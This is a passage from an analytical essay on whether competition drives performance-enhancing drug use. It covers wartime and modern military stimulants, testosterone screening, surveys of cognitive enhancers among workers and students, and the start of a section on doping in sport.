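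The Royal Navy is a better example of a response to the enemy. Pugh's companion study of naval policy, *'Not … like a rum-ration'* (2017), identifies the German use of Pervitin as the event that prompted the navy's interest. Mellanby wrote to the navy's medical director in November 1940 about the value of Benzedrine and similar drugs "for war purposes". In September 1941 the navy became the first British service to approve Benzedrine on operations, though only for "exceptional circumstances". Pugh attributes its lead over the RAF to conditions at sea. Ships carried their own doctors, who could control the tablets, and crews could go for days without relief. News from Germany reached both services, so it cannot explain why the navy approved the drug 14 months before the RAF.

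Some airmen took Benzedrine without official permission. Roland Winfield, an RAF doctor who flew on operations to study fatigue, reported in 1941 that the drug was popular and that "surreptitious" use was "beginning to be established". A junior officer tried to develop a chocolate bar containing it for crews who came down at sea, until the RAF's medical leadership told him to leave such research to its experts. A ban was hard to enforce because anyone willing to sign a pharmacist's poisons register could still buy the tablets. Pugh thinks there is too little evidence to say how widespread unofficial use was or whether it influenced policy.

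In the summer of 1942, the RAF's vice chief of staff, Wilfrid Freeman, was still defending the ban to Winston Churchill's office. Bomber crews often flew several times in two or three days, and he argued that giving them a stimulant without enough rest would "whip the tired horse". He also said that doctors would have to test every pilot's reaction to the drug, and he feared that regular users would break down sooner. His objections all concerned harm to the RAF's own men, and he held to them although he knew the army and navy had cautiously approved Benzedrine.

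Two reports led the RAF to change its policy. On 3 September its own research committee interpreted the Medical Research Council's advice about people with important decisions to make as ruling out Benzedrine for pilots and navigators. The committee recommended it for others, especially air gunners. Later that month Winfield reported on 20 bombing operations. He thought the whole crew could take the drug on every operation of a six-month tour, as long as each man decided for himself. In November, less than three months after the committee's report, the RAF approved the drug for aircrews, ending the limit on people who make decisions.

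By then Bomber Command was under severe strain. Since April 1942 its heavy bombers had flown without a second pilot, so most pilots had no relief on long flights. Heavy losses had left one of its groups with many inexperienced crews, who were more likely to be lost themselves. Tactical notes from that group in 1943 linked tiredness to much higher losses on the way home. The reasons that Pugh found in the files concern keeping airmen awake and alive rather than matching Pervitin, though Germany's defences did make the drug more valuable by exhausting crews and making them hard to replace.

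### Wakefulness or morale?

The historian Nicolas Rasmussen explains British and American motives differently. In *Medical science and the military* (2011), he argues that military men adopted amphetamine because they judged that it raised confidence, aggression and morale. He adds that leading scientists tested the drug thoroughly but never found solid grounds for approving it, and that their results came too late to matter.

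Pugh replies that the RAF mistrusted those effects. In a 1943 pamphlet, the Air Ministry warned crews that Benzedrine could make a man feel "on top of things" while he was making "all sorts of mistakes". The veterans Pugh heard from also spoke almost entirely about staying awake. One radio operator compared the tablets to aspirin, which you took if you needed it.

The pamphlet is better evidence than the veterans' memories. Pugh points out that people remember past emotions poorly, that the RAF had told crews the drug was for wakefulness, and that veterans may have avoided words like "euphoric" because they suggest recreational drug use. But the pamphlet came out after the decision, and Winfield's report did include striking testimony about determined crews.

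Rasmussen has a good case that the science was weak. Winfield flew with the men he was studying and knew who had taken Benzedrine, so his hopes could have biased his observations. But the RAF could easily have adopted Benzedrine for wakefulness on weak evidence. Even if Rasmussen is right that the RAF wanted bolder crews, it would have wanted that advantage in combat whatever German crews were taking.

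### The American "go pills"

Sources disagree about whether the US military gave stimulants to its troops in the Second World War. Rasmussen counts it among the militaries that did, while *Stimulant Use in Extended Flight Operations* (Cornum, Caldwell and Cornum, 1997) says that American troops reportedly had no access to the drugs. Official use in the US Air Force began in 1960, when Strategic Air Command, which flew the nuclear bombers, approved amphetamine for limited use. Tactical Air Command, which flew the fighters, followed in 1962. Aircrews came to call the tablets "go pills", and the sedatives that helped them sleep afterwards "no-go pills".

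Control of stimulants was loose at first. A helicopter pilot who served in Vietnam told Cornum and colleagues that they were available "like candy". A fighter pilot who took amphetamine in Vietnam and during the 1989 invasion of Panama remembered feeling "wired" in Vietnam but just wide awake in Panama. Cornum and colleagues attributed the difference to the small, medically supervised doses in Panama.

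The best figures come from the 1991 Gulf War. After the war, Tactical Air Command sent its fighter pilots an anonymous survey, and 464 of them, about 43 percent, replied. According to an Air Force appendix titled *Use of Stimulant/Sedative Medications*, 65 percent of respondents took go pills on the deployment to the Gulf and 57 percent took them during the air war. A published abstract, *The use of amphetamines in U.S. Air Force tactical operations* (1995), instead gives 65 percent for the deployment and the war combined. The appendix's figures are probably the better guide because they are more detailed.

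Most users took the pills only now and then:

| Use during the air war | Share of users | Share of all who replied |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 17% | about 10% |
| Occasional | 58% | about 33% |
| Once | 25% | about 14% |
| Never | – | 43% |

Later reports sometimes mistook percentages of users for percentages of all pilots, which makes routine use look nearly twice as common. More than half of the pilots did not reply, so the true rates could be well above or below these figures.

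Sources also disagree about when the Air Force withdrew the pills and when it brought them back. Cornum and colleagues date the withdrawal to March 1991, when the chief of staff banned in-flight medication soon after the victory. Press accounts more often give 1992 for the ban and 1996 for the pills' return. Yet in a spring 1997 article, Cornum and colleagues were still asking the Air Force to lift the ban. They may have written it before the reversal, or the Air Force may have reversed the policy quietly. The ban had ended by October 2001, when a bomber crew flew to Afghanistan with amphetamines that the flight doctor had authorised.

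For several years, the Air Force gave up a drug that most users in the Gulf had called essential to their missions. Cornum and colleagues suspected that leaders feared addiction, bad publicity during the government's campaign against drugs, and commanders who would give crews pills instead of proper rest. With the war over, the Air Force had less to lose by going without the drug, so the same worries mattered more.

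US Navy pilots hardly used go pills. They took them three times in the first two years they were allowed to, relying instead on coffee and cola, according to *NAVY: NO TO "GO PILLS"*, a Military.com item citing the *Virginian-Pilot* newspaper. The navy then tightened its controls further. Navy and Air Force pilots served in the same military and faced the same enemies, so something else must explain such a large difference, such as the length of their flights or the attitudes of their commanders and doctors.

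Use was also low among Air Force special tactics airmen, who fight on the ground with other special operations troops. *Survey of Stimulant Use in U.S. Air Force Special Tactics Operators* (Caldwell, Ogle and colleagues, 2013) covered 74 of them. Only 12 had taken a go pill in a war zone. Many more had taken one at their home base, but usually just once, probably as the test dose that doctors required before deployment. Of the 56 who answered a question about caffeine in war zones, 35 drank it there every day. Psychologists whom the airmen knew reviewed parts of the survey, so some may have understated their drug use. Even so, these men worked long hours in dangerous places with a stimulant available, and most used only coffee and energy drinks.

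### Is consent possible under command?

American aircrew, like the RAF's, could refuse the tablets, and some did. But being allowed to refuse didn't mean that airmen knew enough to choose well. The RAF wanted doctors to give each airman a trial dose on the ground, but Pugh found no sign that squadrons did this, and a single doctor could be responsible for up to 2,000 people. Some airmen probably first learned how Benzedrine affected them while flying over Germany. By contrast, the American Tactical Air Command tested all its aircrews on the ground first.

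*Human Performance Enhancement* (2018), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls soldiers an "inherently vulnerable population" because commanders can pressure them without meaning to. It recommends four conditions for giving soldiers drugs, set out by the army researcher Michael Russo: soldiers give informed consent, the drug is safe for the operation, they use it for its intended purpose and at the right dose, and the military has first fully explored alternatives to drugs.

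Russo's last condition is perhaps the hardest to meet, because the people who decide whether to offer a soldier a pill often also decide how much he sleeps. In the Gulf War survey, 38 percent of pilots reported duty days of more than 14 hours, and 23 percent had less than six hours of rest between duties. A pilot on such a schedule can decline the pill, but he still has to fly. He may sincerely say that he chose the drug and that it was essential, even though a longer rest would have made it unnecessary.

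The 2002 Tarnak Farm bombing led to a legal case that raised the question of consent. On the night of 17 April, US Air National Guard pilots Harry Schmidt and William Umbach were flying F-16s over Afghanistan when they saw gunfire near Kandahar. It came from Canadian soldiers on a training exercise. Controllers told Schmidt to hold fire, but he said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a bomb that killed four of the soldiers and wounded eight.

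The pilots' lawyers argued that the Air Force had pressed them to take Dexedrine, a brand of amphetamine, and that the drug might have clouded their judgment. According to the defence, the pills were voluntary under the Air Force's consent form, but a commander could ground a pilot who refused. The lawyers also blamed commanders for not telling the pilots about the exercise. A coalition investigation instead found that the pilots had failed to show proper flight discipline and had broken the rules of engagement. In 2004 an Air Force general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

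The finding leaves open whether the drug contributed, since a pill could be one reason a pilot's discipline fails. But nothing about the bombing shows that it did, and a tired pilot without a stimulant might have made the same mistake. CNAS reports that some studies link stimulants to overconfidence, risk-taking or poor judgment, while others do not. If the defence was right about the consent form, the form matters whatever caused the bombing, because a pilot who expects to lose his place on a mission for refusing a pill is under direct pressure from his commander, not from the enemy's drug use.

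### How much do the drugs help?

A modern experiment gives some idea of what an air force would lose by refusing prescription stimulants. Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, recruited 32 members of the Royal Netherlands Air Force, 21 of them pilots. Each was meant to spend three nights at the research centre, and all but two did. Around midnight, after about 17 hours awake, they took 200 mg of modafinil (a newer drug that promotes wakefulness), 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which one they had taken. The participants then repeated tests of attention and reaction time six times until 8 a.m.

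Modafinil and caffeine both beat the placebo on five of the six measures, including reaction time, missed signals and sleepiness, but not on accuracy in steering a dot on a screen. The two drugs did not differ significantly for the first four hours after the dose. By six hours, people on modafinil were reacting faster than people on caffeine, and by eight they also had fewer lapses of attention and felt less sleepy.

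Caffeine therefore gave much of the benefit, at least in the first half of the night. A force that refused modafinil but allowed caffeine would fall behind mainly on longer missions. But Wingelaar-Jagt and colleagues used simple laboratory tasks, and note that stimulants tend to help less in real flight than in simulators, perhaps because danger already keeps pilots alert.

Some missions are longer. In June 2025 seven American B-2 bombers, each with two crew members, flew for 37 hours from Missouri to Iran and back to bomb nuclear sites. *Cat naps, 'piddle packs' and amphetamines*, a CNN article by Williams about the raid, does not report whether the crews took drugs. Its evidence on go pills comes from Melvin Deaile, who flew a record 44-hour B-2 mission to Afghanistan in 2001 and had no inside knowledge of the 2025 raid. Deaile took one amphetamine tablet at sunset and another after commanders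 ordered the crew to turn back for a second bombing run. He and the other pilot also took turns sleeping on a cot behind their seats, and had taken sleeping pills in the days before the flight.

### Testosterone screening in 2026

The Pentagon's latest drug policy concerns testosterone, and it seems to owe more to enthusiasm than to a need to keep troops awake. In July 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced yearly testosterone checks for male troops aged 30 and over. He wanted service members to operate at their "absolute best", according to SCMP's *Trump defence chief Hegseth unveils plan to test US troops* (2026). The test is mandatory, but ABC News' *Hegseth directs troops over 30 to have testosterone checked* (2026) explains that men with a diagnosed deficiency can choose whether to have replacement therapy.

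The testosterone policy bears on enhancement, even though testosterone is not mainly a drug for the mind. Treating a real deficiency is ordinary medicine, so much depends on where doctors set the threshold for deficiency. *Routine testosterone screening of US troops may require extensive follow-on care* (Kime, 2026) describes a study in which 100,691 active-duty soldiers fell below the medical threshold on a single morning test. Yet only a very small percentage of men have the medical condition called testosterone deficiency, according to ABC News' *Pentagon 'temporarily rescinds' new testosterone guidelines* (2026). Doctors may therefore offer treatment to many men who have a low result but are not ill. Experts told Mogensen, in *Scientific American*'s *Pentagon pauses controversial testosterone policy guidelines*, that too little evidence supports broadly screening men who have no symptoms.

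The rollout was disorderly. The Pentagon published detailed clinical guidance on 2 September and took it down the next day, though its interim guidance on screening stayed in force. An adviser to Hegseth said that someone had posted a draft by mistake and that it needed to reflect current science. The withdrawn document had "Human Performance Optimization" in its title. Its replacement, issued two weeks later, had a more medical title, *Testosterone Deficiency in the Male Service Member* (Defense Health Agency, 2026). By 18 September the Pentagon was moving ahead with mandatory testing for men and had left women out for the time being, according to PBS News' *Pentagon moves forward with mandatory testosterone testing for most male troops* (2026).

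Hegseth did not mention what rival armies do when he stated his aim. In 2018, CNAS had similarly proposed measuring soldiers' testosterone during intense training and restoring it to normal where necessary. Its reasons were that hard training lowers testosterone and that stronger soldiers could carry more armour.

### Rivalry, fatigue and enthusiasm

Military writers argue for stimulants in openly competitive terms. Cornum and colleagues reject comparisons with doping because "war is not a sporting event" and armed forces should seek every advantage. CNAS likewise says that the whole purpose of military technology is to gain an unfair advantage. These writers want an advantage regardless of what drugs the enemy takes, so the RAF's two-year wait after hearing about Pervitin is not evidence against their argument.

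But stimulant use mostly tracks tiredness. If an edge over the enemy were the main reason for it, use should be highest where the contest with the enemy is closest. During the air war against Iraq, the share of pilots who took go pills ranged from 3 percent in some units to 96 percent in others, though all of them were fighting the same enemy. The rate was higher in units that flew long patrols, and pilots took the pills according to the mission's demands and their own fatigue. They felt most at risk while refuelling in the air or flying home after a strike, when the main danger was falling asleep.

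People also took stimulants when there was no enemy to outperform. One American fighter pilot routinely used go pills to fly from the United States to bases in Germany, Japan and Thailand. On one crossing, a group of aircraft had to divert to England because some of the pilots couldn't stay awake. In Britain, the Royal Navy and merchant fleet ordered about 28 million Benzedrine tablets between August 1942 and June 1943 for the survival kits in lifeboats and rafts. That is more than a third of the estimated wartime total for Britain's armed forces. If the tablets keep a shipwrecked sailor awake until rescuers find him, he doesn't benefit at anyone else's expense.

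Fatigue therefore better explains who took the pills, but competition helps to explain why they were so tired. Bomber Command sent exhausted crews back to Germany because it was at war and short of men, and the B-2 crew in 2001 turned back for a second run because commanders wanted more targets hit. If a stimulant makes a 44-hour mission possible, commanders can plan more missions of that length, and the next crew will need the drug to do what has become a normal job. Cornum and colleagues saw no sign of such abuse in recent American operations, though they accepted that commanders had misused stimulants in the Second World War and possibly in Vietnam.

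The pressure an airman feels from his crew also differs from the pressure in a contest for promotion. The others are safer if he stays awake, so they may want him to take the drug, and he may feel he owes it to them. In Caldwell and colleagues' survey, 43 of 73 airmen ticked more physical energy as a reason for using energy drinks, making it the most common reason. Six said that friends used or recommended the drinks, and none said that leaders had encouraged it.

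## Do competitive workplaces push people to take cognitive-enhancing drugs?

Office workers and students should be a better test of the race account than airmen, because nobody orders them to take a drug and many compete for a limited number of promotions or top grades, like the two clerks in the model. In 2008 such a race seemed to have begun among scientists. The journal *Nature* polled its readers online, and one in five of the 1,400 who answered said they had used a prescription drug to improve their focus, concentration or memory without a medical need. The poll covered modafinil, beta blockers (heart drugs that also calm the nerves) and methylphenidate, a stimulant for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) that is often sold as Ritalin.

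But the *Nature* readers chose whether to answer the poll, and people who have taken such drugs were probably keener to do so. *Pharmacological Neuroenhancement in the Field of Economics* (Dietz, Soyka and Franke, 2016) recounts that critics soon made this point. *Using Caffeine Pills for Performance Enhancement* (Brand and Koch, 2016) reports that in a large survey of German university teachers and professors, who do similar work to the *Nature* readers, only 1 percent admitted ever using a drug this way. The *Nature* readers came from 60 countries, which may explain part of the gap, but a twentyfold difference suggests that how people entered the sample mattered a great deal.

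Dietz and colleagues ran a similar poll in December 2014 on the website of *Handelsblatt*, a leading German business newspaper. Of the 954 readers they analysed, 19.0 percent had at some time used a prescription or illegal drug for enhancement. This result is similar to the *Nature* figure but is not strong confirmation of it, because the two polls share the same weakness and the *Handelsblatt* poll covered a broader range of drugs, including cocaine, ecstasy and antidepressants.

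### Users who don't admit it

Surveys can also miss users who prefer to keep quiet. Franke, Bagusat and colleagues (2013), in *Use of illicit and prescription drugs for cognitive or mood enhancement*, checked for this by asking German-speaking surgeons in two ways. They handed out questionnaires at five conferences in 2011 and got usable answers from 1,145 surgeons, about a third of those they approached. When they asked directly, 8.9 percent said they had ever taken a prescription or illegal drug purely for cognitive enhancement. They also used *randomised response*, which uses chance to hide what any one answer means and which researchers have also used with athletes.

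Each surgeon thought of a birthday, such as their mother's. If it fell in the first ten days of a month, they answered a harmless question about whether it was in the first half of the year. Otherwise they answered the question about drugs. Nobody could tell which question a surgeon had answered, but the number of "yes" answers to the harmless question can be estimated from the calendar. Of 1,105 surgeons, 328 answered "yes". About 363 would be expected to get the harmless question, and about 180 of those to answer "yes". That leaves about 148 "yes" answers among the roughly 742 surgeons who got the drug question, or 19.9 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 15.9 to 23.9 percent.

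The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, although surgeons who skipped the puzzle and ticked a box at random would have inflated it. If the true rate were 8.9 percent, about a quarter of the surgeons would have had to answer at random to produce an estimate of 19.9 percent, so carelessness alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

Both figures count use at any point in a surgeon's life. When asked directly, only 3.0 percent reported use in the past year and 0.8 percent in the past week. Users started at an average age of 24, while the average surgeon in the survey was 43. Many probably first tried a drug as students or junior doctors, so the lifetime rate is weak evidence of whether competition between surgeons pushes them to take drugs.

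Researchers can also get around employees' secrecy by asking other people about their drug use. Darwig, Gaum and colleagues (2022), in *The relevance of pharmacological neuroenhancement for stress and resilience*, asked 152 German occupational physicians, who look after employees' health at work, what share of their employees regularly took prescription drugs to perform better. The average estimate was 10.9 percent, but this mostly reflects what the doctors suspect. Their estimates varied widely, with a standard deviation almost as large as the average, and four in five said that employees never or rarely asked them about such drugs. They may also see struggling employees more often than others.

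### Which substances count, and over what period?

The definition of an enhancer can change the reported rate of use more than secrecy does. In *A survey of substance use for cognitive enhancement by university students*, Schelle, Olthof and colleagues (2015) found rates of 1.7 percent for prescription drugs, 1.3 percent for illegal drugs, and 45.6 percent for "lifestyle drugs" such as caffeine among 1,503 Dutch students. *To Dope or Not to Dope* gives a rate of 7.6 percent for prescription drugs among students in Switzerland, or 13.8 percent when alcohol and other drugs of abuse are included. *Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university* (2025) covers only supplements, which 11.5 percent of 287 students had tried.

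Estimates also depend on whether a survey counts everyone who has ever taken a drug, even once, or only current users. *Robust Resilience and Substantial Interest* (Singh, Bard and Jackson, 2014) reports a 2012 survey of 877 students in the UK and Ireland. In that survey, 9.4 percent had at least once used methylphenidate, modafinil or Adderall, a brand of mixed amphetamine salts, to think better. But only 3.4 percent were currently using modafinil for this purpose, and under 1 percent were using each of the other two.

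The best recent overview is a German review by Milin, Ebel and Schäfer (June 2026), *Leistungssteigernde Mittel im Alltag und im Arbeitsleben* ("Performance-enhancing substances in everyday life and work"). It includes a survey of 22,101 German adults and another of 4,166 workers in four German occupations. The table lists both groups alongside the surgeons and the newspaper readers.

| Group | Ever used | Used in the past year | Rate once caffeine counts |
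|---|---|---|---|
| German-speaking surgeons (asked directly) | 8.9% | 3.0% | – |
| Workers in four German occupations | 8.4% | 2.9% | – |
| German adults (prescription drugs only) | 5.5% | 3.7% | 69.9% (past year) |
| *Handelsblatt* readers (self-selected) | 19.0% | – | 88.0% (ever) |

The most useful figure for the workforce comes from *Effort–Reward Imbalance at Work and Prescription Drug Misuse* (Sattler and von dem Knesebeck, 2022), which surveyed 11,197 employees recruited offline from across Germany. Of these, 2.6 percent reported taking prescription drugs in the past year to support their mental performance without medical need. Some may still have hidden their use. If employees underreport as much as the surgeons seem to have done, the true figure could be around 6 percent, which is still a small minority.

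Rates are higher in some other places. Dietz and colleagues mention a survey of 1,186 employed people in Jordan, mostly teachers, which used an anonymising technique and estimated that 15.4 percent had used prescription drugs in the past year. Estimates for American students range from 5 to 35 percent, though many of the studies behind them count students who took stimulants for fun or to lose weight.

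It is harder to say whether use is growing. *Beyond attention* (2026) cites a global survey in which past-year use rose from 5 percent in 2015 to 14 percent. It describes this as the rate in the general population, but the figures appear to come from a voluntary online drug survey, and people who volunteer for such surveys tend to use more drugs. *The rising use of cognitive enhancement drugs and predictors of use* (Tully, Bridge and colleagues, 2024) reports an increase during the COVID-19 pandemic in a convenience sample of 736 British students and university staff. At the University of Mainz in Germany, by contrast, past-year use among students, counting cannabis, rose from 10.4 percent in 2019 to 11.3 percent in 2020, then fell to 8.0 percent in 2021.

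The common stories about programmers on modafinil and bankers on Adderall are anecdotes. Milin and colleagues give no separate figures for technology or finance workers, and the closest substitute is the *Handelsblatt* poll, which is twelve years old and was open to anyone online. Journalists have overstated the use of these drugs before. *Smart Drugs “As Common As Coffee”* (2011) describes news articles that called them "brain steroids" and made their use seem widespread.

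### Do people under pressure use more?

Even if average use is low, competition could still push people in the most competitive jobs to take drugs. If so, people under more pressure should be more likely to take them. Franke and colleagues asked the surgeons to rate the pressure to perform at work from 0 to 5. For each additional point, the odds of having used a drug were 1.327 times as high (95 percent confidence interval 1.010 to 1.743).

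Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If a surgeon has an 8 percent chance of being a user, the odds are 8 to 92, and multiplying them by 1.327 raises the chance to about 10 percent. Over all five steps from the bottom of the scale to the top, the odds would roughly quadruple, but the interval is wide enough that the increase could be anything from 5 percent to sixteenfold. The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower ratio of 1.290, and its interval starts at 1.000, which would mean no link.

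Drug use was more strongly linked to income than to pressure, and it had no detectable link to working hours. The surgeons rated their pressure in 2011, years after many of them had first taken a drug. Ambitious people may both feel more pressure and be more willing to try drugs, in which case lowering the pressure would do little to reduce drug use.

Sattler and von dem Knesebeck dealt with the problem of timing by asking employees about their work first and about their drug use a year later. They measured effort, such as a growing workload, and reward, which included promotion prospects and job security. Neither effort, reward, nor the balance between them had a statistically significant link with later drug use. If fear of losing out to colleagues drove people to take drugs, employees with insecure jobs or poor prospects should probably have been more likely to take them. The researchers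 might have missed a weak link, though, because only 286 people in the sample had used drugs that year.

Overcommitment, which means throwing oneself into a job and needing approval for it, did predict use. More effort at work went with more drug use a year later among highly overcommitted employees, but with less among the least overcommitted. The effect of workload therefore seems to depend on people's attitude to work, which makes it hard to blame the workplace alone. Tomažič and Kovačič Čelofiga (2022), in *The Role of Different Behavioral and Psychosocial Factors*, describe a similar pattern in an earlier study, where a competitive climate made people more favourable to enhancers only if they scored high on narcissism, manipulativeness or psychopathy.

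The German employees also moved in and out of drug use. Of the 502 who had ever used by the first survey, 399 reported no use in the following year. Of the 286 who used that year, 183 had not reported any earlier use. If employees were competing in a race to use these drugs, those who stopped should fall behind, so users should be reluctant to quit. Some of these people may have forgotten or hidden their earlier use, but most seem to have taken the drugs for a while and then carried on working without them.

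Stress and drug use can also increase each other. Darwig and colleagues surveyed 704 German students twice, a month apart. More stressed students used more enhancers a month later (a standardised effect of 0.179), and students who used more enhancers were more stressed a month later (0.11). Both effects are small. Students scored one point for each kind of caffeine product or similar mild aid they used and two for each prescription or illegal drug. Since about 77 percent of the larger student sample used mild aids and only 5.4 percent used the stronger drugs, the result mostly reflects the use of coffee and energy drinks.

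The best hint that competition itself matters comes from a national US study of more than 10,000 students, which Schelle and colleagues cite. It found more non-medical stimulant use at colleges with more competitive admissions. However, the study also counted recreational use, and use was higher in the north-east too, so selective colleges may differ in ways that have little to do with competition, such as how easily students can get the drugs.

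### Does other people's use make someone more willing?

Even a reliable link between pressure and drug use would not show that people take drugs because their rivals do, since pressure can also come from a manager, a deadline or a patient on the operating table. A link between a person's drug use and their friends' use is ambiguous too, because drug users may choose friends who also use drugs, and friends may supply the drugs.

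An experiment can avoid this problem by changing what people believe about others. Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of Contextual Factors and Substance Characteristics on Perspectives toward Cognitive Enhancement*, used a vignette experiment, in which each participant reads a short invented story whose details vary at random. German students imagined someone with an important exam coming up who learns about a substance that improves academic performance. Depending on the version, none, half or all of the person's fellow students used such substances. Participants then rated how willing they would be to take it, from 0 ("under no circumstances") to 9 ("in every case").

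Participants were more willing to take the drugs when half of the fellow students used them than when none did, and more willing still when all did. They were also more willing if the person in the story was among the worst 5 percent of students, which suggests a wish to catch up. But 62.7 percent refused outright. In the most tempting version, a struggling student could take a nearly harmless over-the-counter drug that everyone else used and no rule forbade. Even then, predicted willingness was only 3.60.

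A second experiment shows the size of the effect more clearly. Sattler, Mehlkop and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluating the drivers of and obstacles to the willingness*, told 2,877 students about someone considering a prescription drug to help with memorising. Willingness to take the drug was 29 percent higher if half of the person's friends and acquaintances used such drugs than if none did, and 32 percent higher if all of them did. These increases amount to only about a third of a point, because average willingness was 1.08 out of 9. Again, about two-thirds of participants refused outright.

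Other people's use therefore somewhat affects willingness to take a drug, at least in a hypothetical scenario, which fits an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. But the students may not have been thinking about rivals. If half of someone's friends take a drug, it is probably tolerable and socially acceptable, and learning that the other half take it too adds little. That would explain why going from half to all made so little difference in the second experiment, although it did make a further difference in the first.

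Neither experiment involved colleagues at work. *The Rationale for Consuming Cognitive Enhancement Drugs in University Students and Teachers* (Sattler, Sauer and colleagues, 2013) did include working people, but it varied a drug's benefits and side effects rather than how many colleagues took it. University teachers were less willing to take the drug than students, averaging 0.77 out of 9 against 1.38. We'd expect the opposite if professional competition made the drugs more tempting, though the teachers were also older.

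Most British and Irish students in Singh and colleagues' survey said that knowing about other users would not make them feel pressured, though about a third of users said it would. Yet students who knew of others using smart drugs had roughly twice the odds of being further along a scale from never having heard of a drug, to not being interested in it, to considering it, to using it. Part of this link is almost automatic, because someone who knows users is likely to have heard of the drugs.

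Supply may explain some of the rest, since three-quarters of methylphenidate users got the drug from friends. But it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because most modafinil users bought theirs online, and knowing other users was nearly as strongly linked to modafinil use as to methylphenidate use. In *Towards a Moral Ecology of Pharmacological Cognitive Enhancement in British Universities*, one participant imagines being the only one of a group of friends not taking the drugs and says "I'd feel more inclined to take it". He could equally be describing indirect coercion or a wish to fit in.

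### Do the drugs make healthy people think better?

The race model applies only if a drug gives its users an advantage or people believe it does. For rested, healthy adults, the advantage seems to be small. In *How effective are pharmaceuticals for cognitive enhancement in healthy adults?*, Roberts and colleagues (2020) pooled the results of placebo-controlled trials and found a small overall benefit from methylphenidate, a smaller one from modafinil and none from dextroamphetamine. An earlier systematic review of modafinil and methylphenidate concluded that these drugs do less than people expect, and Milin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2026.

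Most trials use short tests of single abilities, such as recalling a list of words, but office work more often involves problems with many possible answers. Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *Not so smart?*, tried to imitate such work with the knapsack problem, in which people choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Healthy volunteers solved these puzzles on methylphenidate, modafinil, dextroamphetamine and a placebo. On the drugs, they spent longer on each puzzle and made more moves, but the sets they chose were worth less on average. Their chance of finding the best possible set did not change significantly. Some people who did better than average on the placebo did worse than average on the drugs.

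If real work resembles the knapsack problem, an employee on a stimulant would work harder and get less done. They might not notice, because extra effort can feel like progress, and an employer who rewards long hours might not notice either. The drug could then bring a promotion without improving anyone's work. In the model, this would mean a negative shared gain but a positive rank gain. But one laboratory task cannot show how often this happens in real workplaces.

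The drugs are more useful to people who are short of sleep. Franke and colleagues note that stimulants and modafinil have no consistent effect in healthy people who have slept, but reduce the decline in performance during night shifts and sleep loss. This fits the reasons users give. Among the *Handelsblatt* readers who had used prescription or illegal drugs, 72 percent mentioned tiredness and 61 percent mentioned stress or pressure to perform. Of the British and Irish students who had taken modafinil, 61 percent had used it to offset lost sleep. As with the airmen, competition may have helped make these people tired, but they took the drugs mainly to stay awake.

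### Why most people abstained

Of the drug cases, this one fits the race account least well. Students and office workers compete, many of them have heard of the drugs, and no testers are waiting to catch them, yet most have never taken one. In Darwig and colleagues' student survey, 83 percent believed that some people took prescription or illegal drugs to think better, while only 1.6 percent had done so themselves in the past month. (The 5.4 percent mentioned earlier includes students who took something, mostly cannabis, to cope with the stress of studying.)

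Lack of access is one reason some students who consider these drugs never take them. Of the British and Irish students who had considered methylphenidate but never tried it, about half said they couldn't get it. Only 16 percent mentioned side effects, and 9 percent mentioned that it was illegal. The law probably stops more students than those 9 percent, because prescription rules are a large part of why the drug is hard to get. But access can't be the main reason overall, since two-thirds of all the students had never heard of the drugs or weren't interested in them.

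Side effects and price also deter people. In the memory-drug experiment, willingness was 37 percent lower if every user had side effects than if one in a million did, and 32 percent lower if ten pills cost €100 than if they were free. Moral objections were even more strongly linked to willingness, which was about a third lower for each step closer to "absolutely not moral" in students' ratings of such drug use on a seven-point scale. In the exam experiment, a university ban reduced willingness about as much without a penalty as with one. The last two results suggest that many people abstain on principle, which a model of gains and penalties can represent only by counting guilt or disapproval among the personal drawbacks of taking the drug.

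Secrecy probably also reduced the pressure to use enhancers. In *Towards a Moral Ecology*, most participants said they would not feel confident telling people they knew about using enhancers, because of the stigma. If users keep quiet, abstainers can't see rivals pulling ahead and have less reason to worry, whereas an office leaderboard of the heaviest AI users makes adoption visible to everyone. But secrecy can also add to the pressure, because it is harder to reassure people that their rivals aren't using enhancers, just as it is harder to reassure them that others are unarmed when guns can be concealed. Brand and Koch told some students that 50 percent of their peers used caffeine pills for studying and others that only 5 percent did. In both groups, students' own attitudes predicted their willingness to take the pills less well, and Brand and Koch suggest that such information might even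 put some people off.

A defender of the race account could reply that competition did push people to take an enhancer, namely caffeine. It is legal, cheap and visible, and 62 percent of German adults drink it to improve their mental performance. But few coffee drinkers would vote for a ban, so caffeine looks more like the beneficial case in the model, with a real shared gain and little downside for each user. Caffeine also makes prescription drugs less attractive, because their users compete mostly against people who have had coffee and so need an advantage over caffeine. In the Dutch air force experiment, modafinil had no significant advantage over caffeine for the first four hours.

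A more effective drug might change this. In the memory-drug experiment, students were 33 percent more willing to take a drug that tripled what they could memorise than one that added 5 percent. But no existing drug comes close to that effect, and a 33 percent increase from such a low starting point would still leave most students unwilling.

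## Why did doping spread in sport, and how well has testing contained it?

Some drugs athletes take are far stronger than anything available to office workers. In 1968 East German doctors gave a woman shot-putter 10 mg a day of Oral-Turinabol, an anabolic steroid (a synthetic relative of testosterone that builds muscle). She had already trained for almost 14 years, yet after 11 weeks on the drug she was throwing about two metres further, and her distances dropped when she stopped. Franke and Berendonk's *Hormonal doping and androgenization of athletes* reproduces her results from a secret report that survived the collapse of the East German state.

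Elite sport is also closer than war or office work to a pure contest for rank. If a drug adds two metres to everyone's throw, the same people win the same medals, and the longer throws have no practical use outside the sport. In the model's terms, almost the whole benefit is rank gain. The shared gain is close to zero, though perhaps not exactly zero, because spectators enjoy records and some drugs may help injured athletes recover. When the shared gain is this small, even a modest risk to health can leave athletes worse off if they all dope.

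Athletes can also lose their living by falling behind. *Attitudes towards Doping and Related Experience in Spanish National Cycling Teams* reports interviews with eight young elite cyclists who were open to doping if they needed it to continue their careers, but only after turning professional. The sample is too small to generalise from, but what they describe is close to indirect coercion.

### Professional cyclists and East German children

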